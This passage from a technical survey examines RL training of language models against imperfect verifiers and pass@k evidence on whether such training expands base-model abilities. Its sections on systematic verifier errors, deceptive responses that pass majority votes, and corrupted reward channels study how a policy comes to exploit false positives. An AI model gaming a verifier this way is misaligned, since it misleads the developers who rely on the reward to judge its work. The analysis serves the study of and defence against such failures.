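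The model also assumes, partly on the basis of experiments with language models, that training only changes how often the network uses each skill. Its theorems therefore can't be evidence that reinforcement learning never creates new skills. Settling that question requires experiments on real networks.

The exponential lower bounds in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* apply to the worst problem that satisfies the assumptions. They rule out a general guarantee that outcome rewards will take a model far beyond its base, but the prompts in a particular mathematics or programming task may share much more structure than in that worst case. The upper bounds depend on a margin γ, which the experiments don't estimate for a language model, so these bounds can't be used to predict how many queries a real training run needs.

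Assuming a single correct response probably overstates the barrier for most tasks. In practice, as with the coverage profile, the barrier depends on the combined probability of all the derivations that the verifier accepts, which can be far larger than the probability of any one of them. If the verifier checks only the final answer, this total includes flawed derivations that happen to reach it, and training reinforces those too.

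## What the theory says when a verifier accepts wrong answers

Most of the guarantees so far need a reward oracle whose scores equal the true reward r\* at least on average. A verifier that accepts wrong responses may not meet that condition, and how much this matters depends on whether its errors repeat. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which are equally likely for every wrong response, from systematic errors, which depend on the prompt and the response. The rate of random errors stays the same throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the policy can learn to produce the responses that trigger them.

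Here, a response is wrong if r\* gives it 0. Barzilai and colleagues raise the possibility that a response reaches the right answer through wrong steps. Such a response is therefore a false positive only if r\* also depends on the steps.

### Random errors make learning slower

Suppose that the verifier accepts a correct response with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and decides afresh each time. If r\* is 1 or 0, the average score of a response is

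f + (t − f)·r\*.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this formula. As long as t exceeds f, correct responses still have a higher average score than wrong ones, so the policy with the highest noisy reward also has the highest true reward. But the gap between the two averages shrinks from 1 to t − f, and detecting the smaller gap takes up to about 1/(t − f)² times as many queries. That factor is about 2 for t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and 100 for t = 0.55 and f = 0.45.

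Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for GRPO. They follow the probability p of a wrong response to one prompt, assuming large groups and small steps. Over training time s it changes at the rate

dp/ds = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)², where J = t − f.

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If J is positive, p falls towards 0; if J is negative, p rises towards 1; and if J is zero, the policy doesn't improve. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, and they estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

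Their formulas for late training imply a larger slowdown when the goal is high accuracy. With an exact verifier, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/s², but only in proportion to 1/s if the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses. For t = 0.75 and f = 0.25, reaching an error of 1% takes about 4 times as many steps as with an exact verifier, and 0.01% takes about 43 times as many.

### Why a small error rate can spoil most accepted responses

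Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and its verifier accepts every correct response and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 responses, the verifier accepts 100 correct ones and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted responses are correct.

Drawing more responses doesn't raise that share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N responses and submits a random accepted one. Let a be the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted, and b the probability that the verifier accepts a draw at all. The submitted response is correct with probability

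(a/b)·(1 − (1 − b)^N).

| Draws | Success with an exact verifier | Success with f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

With few draws, the imperfect verifier is almost as good as an exact one. With many draws, success can't exceed a/b, the share of accepted responses that are correct. This share depends on the base model as well as the verifier. If the model were right only once in 10,000 draws, only about one in 200 responses accepted by the same verifier would be correct. A base model with worse coverage therefore needs a more accurate verifier.

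Training can overcome this limit if the errors are random. If the learner trains its policy to imitate the accepted responses, then samples from the new policy and filters again, each round multiplies the odds of a correct response by t/f, which is 50 here. Over three rounds, the share of correct responses rises from 1% to 34%, then 96%, then 99.9%.

### When the verifier accepts the same wrong responses every time

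If the errors are systematic, the second round has no effect. The verifier has already accepted every response that the new policy gives, and it accepts them all again, so the share stays at 34%.

A policy that always gives one of these false positives has a measured reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The guarantees for online learning still apply to the measured reward, but no longer to the true reward.

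A learner that explores better finds the verifier's false positives sooner. In the example with 1,000 responses and one correct one, suppose the verifier also accepts nine wrong responses. A learner that tries responses in a random order then finds an accepted one after about 91 queries on average instead of 500, but that response is correct only one time in ten. A learner that explores deliberately can also find false positives that a passive learner would probably miss because the base model almost never produces them.

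A KL penalty doesn't favor correct responses over false positives. Suppose the base model gives correct responses 0.1% of the time and false positives 1% of the time. Both get the same measured reward, so reweighting the base model by reward keeps their ratio at 1 to 10, and about 9% of accepted responses are correct whatever the penalty coefficient β.

| β | Measured reward | True reward | True reward with an exact verifier |
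|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 5.7% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 9.1% | 96% |
| near 0 | 100% | 9.1% | 100% |

A strong penalty makes false positives rare, but only by keeping the policy close to a base model that is nearly always wrong.

Ordinary policy-gradient training can do worse than 9%. Rad and colleagues prove that when several ways of answering are equally successful, their simplified version of GRPO concentrates on the one that was most likely at the start. They prove this for correct ways of answering, but the same update applies to a wrong response that the verifier always accepts.

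If the 1% of false positives is a single response, that response takes over because it starts out more likely than the correct one. With a separate logit for each response and many different rejected responses, the correct response falls from 0.1% to about 0.06% of all outputs by the time the verifier accepts half of them, so only about one accepted response in 900 is correct. But if the false positives are 100 unrelated responses with a probability of 0.01% each, the correct response starts out more likely than any of them and takes over. In a real network, false positives that share one trick would probably become more likely together and behave more like a single response.

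J at the start of training does not predict this. In the example, the verifier accepts every correct response and about 1% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.99, and the theory of random errors predicts that learning will be almost unaffected. As the policy produces more of the false positives, the verifier accepts a growing share of its wrong responses, and J falls towards zero. Egashira and colleagues likewise found in controlled experiments that neither J nor the initial error rate predicted the outcome.

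Systematically rejecting correct responses usually does less damage than accepting wrong ones, because training moves the policy towards correct responses that the verifier accepts. It blocks learning on a prompt only when the verifier rejects every correct response that the model can find.

### How the coverage condition returns

To learn how often a verifier is wrong, someone has to check its verdicts against the truth on a sample of responses. Let μ be the distribution of the audited responses and ε the verifier's error rate on them. The error rate under a policy π is the same average with each response reweighted by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), so

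error rate under π ≤ ε·C_π,

where C_π is the largest value of that ratio. This is the data-coverage coefficient from offline learning, with the audit data in place of the preference data.

At ε = 0.1% and C_π = 1,000, the bound is 100%, which gives no information. No better general bound exists, because the verifier's errors could all be on one kind of response that makes up 0.1% of the audited sample. A policy that produces only this kind of response would have a ratio of 1,000, and the verifier would be wrong about all its outputs.

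The bound also determines how many audits a guarantee needs. If an auditor checks n responses and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% for a policy with a ratio of 1,000, ε has to be below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 audits with no errors. If the audited responses come from the base model, C_π is also the policy's base-model coverage. The number of audits needed to trust the verifier then grows in proportion to that coverage, even if the learner explores efficiently enough that its number of reward queries does not.

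New scores from an exact verifier add information about r\*. If the verifier is imperfect, they add information only about its verdicts, and the learner has to infer how those verdicts relate to r\* from the audit, which is a fixed dataset.

As in offline learning, shared structure can weaken the condition. If all the false positives use the same trick, auditing a few of them may be enough to recognise the rest.

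### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for a verifier whose errors are random. The backward correction replaces each score r̃ with

(r̃ − f)/(t − f).

For t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, an accepted response then counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. A correct response averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, so the corrected score is right on average. The method requires both error rates, and its scores become very noisy when t is close to f.

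The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, 1 − t. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by 1 − t if the verifier accepts the response and by −t if it doesn't. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average 0 for a correct response and −0.7 for a wrong one, so the update lowers the probability of wrong responses, which raises the probability of correct ones.

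Both results assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Under this assumption, though, the uncorrected gradient already points in the right direction. The constant f in the average score has no effect on the expected gradient, because raising every response's reward by the same amount doesn't favour any of them. The expected gradient is therefore the true gradient multiplied by t − f. Without a correction, the noise acts like a smaller step size and a KL penalty of β/(t − f) instead of β.

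Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's usual normalisation can cancel their corrections entirely, because it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any shift or rescaling. They therefore apply the corrected weights without that normalisation. Any advantage over uncorrected training must come from effects outside the main theorem, such as the size of the updates, their variance and the balance with the KL penalty.

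If the verifier's errors depend on the content of the response, the expected update has an extra term, the covariance between the error and the gradient. This term can push the policy towards a style that the verifier wrongly accepts, and no choice of constant t and f removes it in general. Cai and colleagues treat their rates as averages in that case and don't claim to remove all the bias.

They also estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected responses to a second verifier. Suppose a checker accepts 300 of 1,000 responses, and the second verifier reviews 70 of the 700 rejections and overturns 7. If the same 10% holds for all 700, the checker wrongly rejected about 70 responses, or 19% of the 370 that count as correct. This estimate reflects the current policy, but it treats every response the checker accepted as correct, so it can't reveal false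 positives.

### Learning from corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study the more general problem in which an unknown corruption function turns the true reward of each state into the observed one. They prove that if any reward function and any corruption function are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst learner.

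The proof resembles the earlier argument about two reward functions that fit the same log. For every world there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to produce the same observations. The learner behaves identically in both, so the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Here the learner can visit every state as often as it likes, but that doesn't help it tell the two worlds apart.

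Limiting the number of corrupted states isn't enough to solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of problems in which at most two states are corrupted, high rewards are common, and the learner can move to any state and stay there. A learner that maximises the observed reward can still end up in a corrupted state forever. With 1,000 states, its long-run regret is then 0.999 per step, out of a maximum of 1. A Bayesian learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one does just as badly for nearly all prior beliefs. It also settles on the state that looks best, and nothing it observes could show that the state is corrupted.

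Random choice among good-looking states does better. A quantilising agent sets a threshold for the observed reward and picks at random from all the states that reach it. If q of the |S| states are corrupted, its long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²,

or about 0.06 when 0.1% of the states are corrupted. The guarantee assumes that high true rewards are plentiful, so that at least half the states have a reward of 1/2 or more, for instance. Difficult proofs and programs are the opposite case, because very few responses to them are correct.

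Other kinds of randomness may not protect the learner. In another example by Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupted state that looks slightly better. A softmax policy over the actions' observed values spends nearly all its time in the corrupted state because many actions lead there. A quantilising agent chooses between the two states rather than among the actions, and picks the good state half the time. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is also a kind of softmax, weighted by the base model's probabilities, so it has a similar weakness if the base model has many ways of producing a false positive.

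### Asking the verifier again

Repeated scoring removes random errors but not systematic ones. Iyengar models the cases in between by giving each response its own probability of acceptance.

A majority vote over several verifier calls can lower the share of accepted responses that are correct. Suppose that 10% of responses are correct and that each call accepts a correct response with probability 0.9. Of the wrong responses, 30% are deceptive, and the verifier accepts these with probability 0.6 and always rejects the rest. With one call per response, about 36% of accepted responses are correct. With many calls, the majority accepts every correct response but also every deceptive one, and the share falls to 27%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers this share whenever it increases the acceptance rate of wrong responses by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

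In this example, a stricter rule that accepted a response only if it passed more than 75% of many verifier calls would solve the problem. Correct responses pass with probability 0.9 and deceptive ones with probability 0.6, so the learner would reject the deceptive ones. No threshold works when deceptive responses pass as often as correct ones.

### Pessimism and fresh audits

A learner can be pessimistic about the verifier by choosing the policy with the highest measured reward minus ε·C_π, the most by which the measured reward could exceed the true reward. The three-line proof from offline learning then shows that the chosen policy's true reward is at most 2ε·C_π below that of any comparison policy π. The learner now avoids responses that the audit hardly covers, even when they are correct.

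In the example with 0.1% correct responses, a policy that always answers correctly has a ratio of 1,000 to the base model. The theory guarantees a shortfall of at most 10% from this policy only if the verifier's error rate on base-model outputs is below 0.005%. The actual rate is 1%, so the theory gives no useful guarantee here.

Auditing accepted responses takes far fewer checks if the aim is to find a correct response rather than to certify the verifier. About one accepted response in 11 is correct, so an auditor needs about 11 checks on average to find a correct one, compared with about 1,000 without the verifier. The model has to generate about 1,000 responses either way. A verifier with systematic false positives can therefore save a lot of human checking, even when training on its verdicts alone would fail.

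Auditing fresh outputs from the current policy avoids the coverage problem because the audit samples from the policy's own distribution, which makes the coverage ratio 1. If thirty checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that policy, so the auditor has to repeat the checks as training changes the policy.

The coverage bound also indicates how often to audit the verifier. If no response more than doubles in probability between audits, the verifier's error rate can at most double. A policy that ends up making some response 1,000 times as likely as under the base model needs about ten doublings, and so about ten audits. To keep the error rate below 10% throughout, with 95% confidence overall, each audit needs about 106 error-free checks. The total is about 1,060, compared with 30,000 for an audit of the base model. Limiting the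 KL divergence wouldn't enforce this schedule, because it doesn't limit the largest probability ratio.

An audit that finds errors gives no such guarantee, but it warns the developer, who must then repair the verifier or change the reward. In the example, false positives start at 1% of outputs. Once they reach 4%, an audit of 106 responses has about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

One way to change the reward is to replace the verifier's verdict with the auditor's on a random share α of responses. Correct responses still have an average reward of 1, but false positives now average 1 − α, so the ratio of correct responses to false positives under the optimal penalised policy rises by a factor of exp(α/β). With 10% of responses audited, the share of accepted responses that are correct rises from 9% to 21% at β = 0.1, and to 94% at β = 0.02. With audits in the reward, a weaker KL penalty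 raises this share, which it couldn't do before. Training may not reach the optimal policy, however. Egashira and colleagues found that occasional steps with an exact verifier prevented some failures, but preventing others required frequent steps.

All of this assumes that the auditor is right. Everitt and colleagues prove a related result for decoupled feedback, in which the learner can observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose at most q states give corrupted observations. The learner can then recover a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, since most of those observations must be correct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only from that state, so no other observation can contradict a corrupted reward that looks good.

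For a language model, the equivalent would be three verifiers of which at most one is ever wrong. Language model judges may not meet this condition, since a third of the wrong answers in one of Iyengar's datasets fooled at least six of eight judges. An auditor adds little protection if it accepts the same wrong answers as the verifier.

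## Experiments on whether checkable rewards take a model beyond its base

Policy-gradient training learns nothing from a prompt on which every attempt fails, so we expect it to help mostly where the base model already sometimes succeeds. To test this, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts at each problem and compare which problems they solve. If the base model solves every problem the trained model solves, training has made existing solutions more reliable without finding new ones.

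### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each response to a problem is correct with probability p, that problem contributes

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a p = 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256. At large k, the average of this chance across problems is therefore roughly the share of problems on which p is well above 1/k. This average measures coverage and is close to the likelihood quantile, except that it adds up the probabilities of all the correct responses to a problem.

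Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model is right 2% of the time on every problem, and the trained model is right 80% of the time on 85% of the problems and never on the rest. With one attempt, the trained model scores 68% and the base model 2%. Their scores are equal at about 94 attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model scores 99% and the trained model 85%.

In practice, researchers draw n responses, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include a correct one:

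1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 256 responses are correct, the estimate of pass@128 is 75%. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, so a single lucky response can settle it.

### Base models that catch up

Much of the later debate responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions that others had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. In most of the tests, each model made 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem.

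The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on questions about images showed the same pattern.

AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, has 30 problems. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of them, and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, another trained model solved one problem that its base model had not, and failed four that its base model had solved.

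Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition-level problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

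By step 450, the model had a net loss of about 43 test problems. The loss is much smaller early in training, and it doesn't always occur. In a comparison of six algorithms, three scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the same test problems, and all six did so on the easier MATH500 benchmark.

Simple changes to training or sampling did not remove the gap. Drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's coverage. The trained model still trailed the base model when sampled more randomly to match the variety of the base model's output.

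Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds the reasoning ability of models trained this way. Their experiments support the narrower claim that these algorithms, at this scale, mostly failed to add to the problems the base model could already solve. The researchers themselves suggest that better exploration, longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

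Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's at every k tested. Offline theory would predict this, since the teacher supplies a dataset that covers good responses the student rarely produces.

### Problems gained and problems lost

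An average can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained and starting models problem by problem. It counts a problem as gained if only the trained model solves it and as lost if only the starting model does. Most models made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at each of the others. OLMo was tested only on mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem.

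| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

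Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of the differences could be chance. On problems where p is about 1/n, two identical models with n attempts each would disagree almost half the time, with equal numbers of gains and losses on average. Chance could explain the differences for Phi-4 and OLMo, but ProRL's difference, 175 losses against 48 gains, is too large.

The ProRL results are the most interesting because *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known claim to the contrary, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. Four of its authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*. *ProRL* trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, using a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model to keep the responses from becoming too uniform.

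Wu and colleagues retested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that was also part of its training data.

| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest budget | Base, largest budget | ProRL, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
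| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

On graph colouring with 20 points, the base model solves only 41% of the puzzles when given 1,024 attempts at each, while the model trained with ProRL solves 88% on the first attempt. This is a new ability for someone who can make only one attempt, but measured by pass@k it is mostly an existing ability made reliable. Training may have generalised from successes on easier colouring puzzles, which the base model solves 10% to 14% of the time.

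Part of ProRL's advantage on such puzzles can also come from formatting. The base model often wrote usable answers in a form that the verifier rejected, whereas ProRL had learned the expected form. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, so their scores are not directly comparable with those originally published for ProRL.

Another experiment compared supervised fine-tuning on written solutions with reinforcement learning using DAPO, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and using the same dataset for both. On Minerva, DAPO solved 41% of problems with one attempt at each, against 36% for fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts it solved 55% against 67%. Compared with the base model, DAPO gained 12 problems and lost 34, while fine-tuning gained 28 and lost 18. The losses from reinforcement learning therefore do not come from a limit of the starting model or the training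 problems.

### Lucky answers at large k

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning can pass. This becomes a bigger problem as the number of attempts, k, grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a more than 99.9% chance in 8,192. Real models don't guess uniformly. For example, ProRL's base model failed on 6 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems even with 8,192 attempts.

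Answer-only scoring probably still favours base models, because their answers are more varied. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers over 32 responses to each problem. On average, the base model's answers were about as varied as a random choice among 3.7 options, compared with 1.9 for ProRL.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Reinforcement learning looks better on this measure than on ordinary pass@k. If training replaces lucky answers with valid derivations, ordinary pass@k at large k may not show the improvement and can even drop.

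Yue and colleagues checked by hand for lucky answers on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model gave at least one response with correct reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that seemed easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Lucky answers occur, but in these checks they were about as common for both models. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect, and they don't cover budgets of thousands of attempts per problem.

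Base models also catch up with the trained models on programming benchmarks, where passing a set of tests by guessing is much harder than guessing a numerical answer. Lucky numerical answers therefore can't fully explain why base models catch up.

### Evidence that training can reach further

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports one of the clearest results in the other direction. It used reinforcement learning to train a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which state conditions that a program's output must satisfy. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of about 300 test problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved.

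The starting model with 256 attempts still scored below the trained model with 8. However, the gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, so the starting model might catch up further with thousands of attempts, as in *The Invisible Leash?*. Even so, the result shows that the starting model does not always score higher at k = 256.

A model might also gain new abilities by combining old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues find that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes its results as in tension with this. Its tasks are chains of small algebra problems, in which each problem needs the result of the one before. When the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. When the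 data included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts.

*OMEGA* (2025) also found that models trained with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills usually failed on problems that needed two of them together, even though they often scored above 69% on each skill. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combined skills improved the individual skills more than training on individual skills improved the combined tasks.

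These findings are compatible if composition, like other behaviours, must start with a high enough probability for training to reinforce it. A model may know every step but chain them so rarely that there is nothing for training to reinforce. A few examples of short chains could raise the probability enough for learning to begin. None of the results described here measures the starting probability in a way that would confirm this.

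Experiments in which the base model earns almost no reward show how much the form of the reward matters. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model to solve mazes, with a reward that required an exact match. The base model almost never succeeded, and reinforcement learning gave poor results until supervised fine-tuning provided a better starting point. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Its average reward on held-out problems was only 0.022 before training, but the reward came in stages, with credit for programs that built as well as for programs that verified, and the model quickly learned to increase it. The paper cautions that a higher staged reward doesn't by itself show that the model got better at writing verified programs.

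A few solutions from a teacher can also make problems the model fails usable for training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each training problem up to 256 times in each of three rounds and picked 20 that the model solved rarely or never. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20, then ran GRPO on a wider set. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain can't come from the reward alone, because the teacher supplied solutions. But the method needed very few of them, which suggests that a small dataset can repair poor coverage if it targets problems the model rarely or never solves.

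### Which theoretical claims these comparisons can test

Pass@k comparisons can separate the effects of the training objective from those of the training algorithm. With an exact reward of 0 or 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the base model's probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor of at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that this policy's pass@k therefore cannot be lower than the base model's for any k. Yet in the runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell even on the training problems. The optimal policy would not have these losses, so they must come from the training algorithm, for instance from updating shared parameters using a few samples per prompt.

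The comparisons are a much weaker test of worst-case lower bounds such as the base-model barrier. A trained model that solves a problem its base almost never solved doesn't contradict the barrier, because that problem may not be a worst case. GRPO's failure on a problem doesn't confirm the barrier either, because another algorithm, or GRPO with a different amount of training, might solve it.

No finite number of attempts can show that a response has probability zero. By the 3/n rule used earlier for audits, a problem that a model fails on all 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate of about 1 in 2,700, and one that it fails on all 256 attempts could have a success rate of 1.2%. At that second rate, a GRPO group of eight responses would contain a correct one about 9% of the time. Ordinary training may therefore still make progress on a problem that the model has failed 256 times.

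As in the Qwen3-8B measurement, the sampling settings can also exclude rare solutions. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and drew only from the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. If one token has probability 99% and another 1%, these settings never produce the second. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their training runs, so training may have drawn responses that the evaluation excluded.

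*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tested more directly how learning depends on coverage by varying the starting probability of its target string.

### Adding deliberate exploration

Early tests of deliberate exploration used preference labels. The paper that introduced XPO reported a preliminary evaluation in which the method needed less data than versions of DPO without an exploration bonus. In the later comparison with SE-POPO, XPO barely beat online DPO according to the judge used in training. Neither test gives direct evidence about coverage, because win rates don't measure whether a model has found responses that its base would hardly ever give.

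More recent work uses verifiers and pass@k. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) use the measure uᵀV⁻¹u from the potential argument to score how much a response differs from those already chosen. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, u comes from the model's averaged internal activations.

The first experiment by Tuyls and colleagues involves no training. The model generates a large pool of responses, and the method repeatedly picks the most novel one to send to the verifier. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by over 50% on four mathematics and programming benchmarks. Tuyls and colleagues note that the method saves verifier queries but not computation, since the model still has to generate the pool. SpannerSampling also saves verifier queries but not computation.

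The second experiment added the novelty score to the reward during GRPO training. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained this way did as well with 80 attempts as the plain GRPO model did with 256. With many attempts per problem, plain GRPO did worse than the base model, and the novelty bonus removed that loss, so its clearest benefit was to keep solutions that training would otherwise have lost. Responses also became less typical of the base model, which suggests wider search but doesn't show that the base model couldn't solve the same problems.

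A bonus of this kind also makes the rewards unequal when every response in a group fails, so the model is updated towards the more novel failures. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the bonus in such a group and leaves novelty alone to determine the update. This pushes the model away from responses that have already failed, but gives no information about which direction leads to a correct one.

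Other methods act only once the model has succeeded. *ExTra* (2026) includes a novelty reward that applies only to correct responses. Over six benchmarks, the full method raised Qwen3-1.7B's average pass@16 from 66.4% with GRPO to 73.2%. The novelty reward alone added 4.2 points. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards a group of k responses if any of them is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For k = 8, the slope of this function is about 120 times as large at p = 1% as at p = 50%, so training concentrates on hard problems. However, a group with no correct responses still gets no reward.

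*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many more variants, including bonuses for uncertain tokens, rarely seen answers and low-probability correct responses.

Exploration bonuses don't always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model that answers questions by retrieving documents, and gave it a small bonus for retrieving a set that no other attempt in the batch had found. When both models had 64 attempts per problem, this version gained four problems over the base model and lost three, a difference that chance could produce. The version trained with only the plain reward gained more. The paper suggests that the bonus had little to add because the base model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem.

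These tests of exploration bonuses used at most 16, 64 or 256 attempts, depending on the test. That is enough to show that a bonus makes rare solutions easier to sample, but not that it lets a model solve problems the base model would miss in thousands of attempts. Showing that would require giving both models as many attempts as in *The Invisible Leash?*, on problems where the base model's success rate is known to be very low.

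## Measured verifier errors and their effect on training

The theory predicts that false positives can redirect training if the policy learns to produce them, while random errors and rejected correct responses mostly slow training down. A single accuracy figure for a verifier is therefore of little use, because it combines these errors. It also matters whether the responses used to measure accuracy came from an ordinary model or from a policy trained against that verifier. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and found that almost all the error rates came from fixed sets of responses, not from a policy being trained against the verifier.

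| Verifier | Responses | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based checkers | Answers to problems from four mathematics datasets | Under 1% of accepted answers were wrong | 14% on average |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | None | 10.4% |
| Language model as grader | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |
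| Original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems | Programs by a base model | 15.3% of those that fuller tests reject | – |

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. It fails mainly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours".

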